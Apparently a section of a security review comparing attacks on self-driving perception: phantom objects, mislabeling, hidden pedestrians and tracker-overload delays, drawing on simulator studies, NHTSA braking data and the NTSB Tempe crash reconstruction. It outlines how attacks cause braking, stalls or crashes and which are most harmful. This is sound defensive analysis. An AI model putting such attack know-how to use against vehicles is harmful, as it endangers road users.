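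A phantom may also leave the car unable to move. Even harmless objects, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, can do this. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) describes a tool that searches for such objects. The tool found nine flaws in Apollo and Autoware, seven of which could stop the car permanently. One of the nine looked like an ordinary programming error, and the others came from excessive caution.

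Apollo allowed 0.4 metres beside each obstacle for a car 2.11 metres wide, so two obstacles less than 2.91 metres apart blocked the path, even if both stood outside a 2.7-metre lane. Autoware kept 1.2 metres clear on each side. In a simulation, it stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside an empty road and hadn't moved half an hour later. When Wan and colleagues drove a real car by hand past a box and a bin, Autoware's planner chose to stop in every recorded frame.

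These experiments show that a phantom need not be in the car's lane, which helps an attacker who can't control its position precisely. They don't show that a detector attack would work, because the objects were real and the software detected them correctly. In other cases the phantom would need the right label. At a four-way stop, Apollo waited indefinitely for two parked bicycles because of a rule that applies only to vehicles and bicycles.

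Records of unwanted braking on public roads are more reassuring. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating sudden braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and no crashes, from an estimated 416,000 cars. When the investigation closed in June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars, and *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 25,900 incidents, with no crashes or injuries. If the incidents were independent and every crash was reported to the regulator, the risk of a crash would very probably be below 1 in 8,000 per incident.

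But these cars had drivers who could press the accelerator, and the totals don't show how hard each car braked or whether a false detection was responsible. An attacker could also choose a busy road and wait until another car was following closely. The records are good evidence that ordinary unwanted braking rarely causes a crash in a supervised car, but much weaker evidence about a deliberate attack on a driverless car.

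### Wrong labels and the Tempe crash

A wrong label usually does less harm if the box stays in place, but labels matter more when traffic rules depend on them. If the detector labels a stop sign "umbrella", the planner has no stop sign to respond to, just as if the detector had missed it.

Labels also help the software predict where an object will go. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. No attack was involved, but the crash shows what can happen when an object's label keeps changing.

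The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
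| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, almost exactly the 20 m/s used in the stopping-distance example. It first detected the woman at roughly 110 metres, more than three times the distance it needed to stop. But each time her label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It predicted that objects labeled "other" would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. None of these predictions had her walking into the car's path, and the software never labeled her a pedestrian.

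When the software detected the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left but needed about 27 metres to stop, even at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause dangerous manoeuvres. After that second, it planned only a gradual slowdown because it was not designed to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a crash. The car hit her at 39 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

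Uber's fear of false alarms was understandable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB figures don't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking. But the one-second delay shows how phantoms can do indirect harm, because engineers who expect them may make the car slower to brake for real people.

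The crash is only indirect evidence about mislabeling attacks. The NTSB named the safety operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. The changing labels came from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), not from an attacked camera. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

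Still, a system with this weakness would be easier to attack than the mislabeling studies suggest. The attacker wouldn't need to produce a specific label, because any label that kept changing would disrupt the prediction. Perturbations that transfer only partly might keep the label changing, though none of the mislabeling experiments discussed earlier measured this.

### Late output

A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 10 metres during a half-second detection delay. Unlike most vanishing attacks, a delay affects every object in view. It also makes positions out of date, so if another car is crossing at 10 m/s, a detection half a second old places it 5 metres behind its actual position.

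*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that such delays cause crashes. Its attack overloads the tracker by making phantoms reappear just before the tracker would delete them. With YOLOv5 and the SORT tracker on a desktop graphics card, detection and tracking took 1,082 ms per frame, compared with 411 ms under *Overload* and 199 ms under Phantom Sponges. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 22, 8 and 4 metres in those times.

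The group then added the delays to Apollo in a simulator. In one scenario another vehicle moved into the car's lane, and in the other the car approached an intersection with a stop sign. These are the shares of runs that ended in a crash, with ten runs per scenario:

| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 10% and 20% | 30% and 40% | 100% and 90% |
| FairMOT | 20% and 20% | 40% and 40% | 100% and 100% |
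| ByteTrack | 0% and 0% | 40% and 40% | 80% and 90% |
| BoT-SORT | 40% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 100% and 100% |

Without an attack, the car never crashed. SlowTrack averaged 95%, though the paper's introduction gives 70%.

The crash rates don't follow the measured delays closely. BoT-SORT took 2,460 ms per frame under Phantom Sponges and the vehicle crashed in about half the runs, while ByteTrack took only 621 ms under SlowTrack and the vehicle crashed in 80% to 90%. Either the simulator used different delays from those in the paper's timing table, or something other than the average delay affects the crash rate. The experiment supports the claim that a delay of around a second can cause crashes, but it doesn't show how much delay is safe.

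The attack also required full access to the detector, and Ma and colleagues added the delay to the simulator directly rather than showing the car attacked images. *SlowPerception* (2024) came closer to a physical test by using videos filmed from a moving vehicle. It measured an average delay of 2.5 seconds, 99% of it from tracking. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 50 metres in that time. With faint noise, however, *TrackFlood* slowed the trackers on a Jetson computer without making them miss a deadline.

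In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues argue that whether the system fails depends on the slowdown, how much spare time the system has, whether it caps the work, and what it does when a result is late. A car that pulls over when its detections stop arriving makes a needless stop, but this is less dangerous than continuing on its last plan with no new detections until the delay ends.

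### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Ordinary accuracy scores penalize missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car braking directly ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed instead scoring detections by how much they change the self-driving car's planned path.

They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the map and the surrounding objects. To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives a probability for every position on a grid, and the score measures the difference between the two:

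score = Σ over future moments of Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a position given the true objects, q is its probability given the detected ones, and the inner sum covers all positions. A perfect detector scores zero.

A simplified example has only two positions, "carry on" and "stop". On an empty road the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a phantom ahead swaps them, the score is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76. If a phantom in a car park changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, the score is about 0.002.

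When Philion and colleagues removed real objects, the score rose most for objects that were close or moving fast. Adding false objects was worst along the car's most likely path. They also ranked the mistakes of a leading lidar detector, and most of the worst included false objects near the car. In the worst one, a false object made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the car would stop.

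In a survey covering 75 scenes where this planner-based score and a standard driving benchmark differed on which errors were more dangerous, participants agreed with the planner-based score 79% of the time. Some participants' comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task.

This is the best evidence here that invented objects can matter as much as missed ones, but the score measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. In the two-position example, missing a pedestrian lowers the probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.1. That scores 1.76, the same as the needless stop, although only the failure to stop injures someone by running them over.

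The ranking of the lidar detector's mistakes also depends on which mistakes it tends to make, and an attacker would cause different ones. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner. A more cautious planner might stop for a roadside phantom that another would ignore.

### Extra sensors and end-to-end models

Most of these tests feed camera detections to a separate tracker and planner. Adding lidar or radar could protect the car, but the benefit depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding a pedestrian from the camera alone does not prevent braking, but a phantom obstacle that only the camera reports can still stop the car. If it brakes only when both sensors agree, a camera phantom has no effect, but hiding a pedestrian from the camera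 prevents braking.

Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections against lidar, which they expect to make attacks harder but not impossible. The Tempe car had cameras, radar and lidar, so extra sensors don't prevent every failure of this kind.

End-to-end driving models use one trained network to turn sensor data into a planned path. They may have no list of boxes for a planner to act on, so hiding or relabeling a box may have no direct equivalent. An attacker could instead optimize directly for a dangerous path. Crash rates from systems with separate modules are therefore a poor guide to how end-to-end models would fail.

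### Comparing the harm

The stopping-distance example allows a direct comparison. The car again travels at 20 m/s towards a pedestrian whom the detector can first find at 50 metres, and it brakes at 6 m/s² once it has a track:

| Failure | Distance left when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 m | Stops 13 m short |
| Wrong label, with the box intact | 46 m | Stops 13 m short, if the planner brakes for any obstacle |
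| Output half a second late | 36 m | Stops 3 m short |
| Pedestrian hidden for the first second | 26 m | Hits the pedestrian at 9 m/s |
| Output 1.08 seconds late | 24 m | Hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s |
| Pedestrian hidden throughout | Never brakes | Hits the pedestrian at 20 m/s |

When an attack fully succeeds, hiding a person or vehicle in the car's path is the most dangerous result. A phantom object on an empty road would cause only a needless stop, unless another car was following too closely. A long delay from box flooding can be almost as dangerous as hiding an object, and more dangerous in heavy traffic, because it affects every object at once.

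The comparison also depends on how often each attack succeeds. In the traffic-sign study, the appearing attack transferred for the whole approach in about five times as many cases as the hiding attack. At that ratio, false signs would do more total harm unless missing a stop sign was, on average, more than about five times as harmful as seeing a false one. It quite plausibly is at a busy junction, where missing the sign can put the car in front of crossing traffic. On a quiet road with a car close behind, the false sign could be worse.

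Crash records don't show which failure does the most harm. NHTSA lists 14 deaths in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and none in its investigation of unexpected braking, but the Autopilot investigation examined how well drivers supervised the system, not how often it missed objects.

The failures may rank differently in surveillance. A half-second delay hardly matters to a guard who needs a minute to respond, but a missed intruder defeats the purpose of the camera. If the alarm responds only to people, labeling an intruder as a dog works as well as hiding them. Phantoms could also do more lasting damage than they do on the road, because guards who receive dozens of false alarms a night may start to ignore the real ones.
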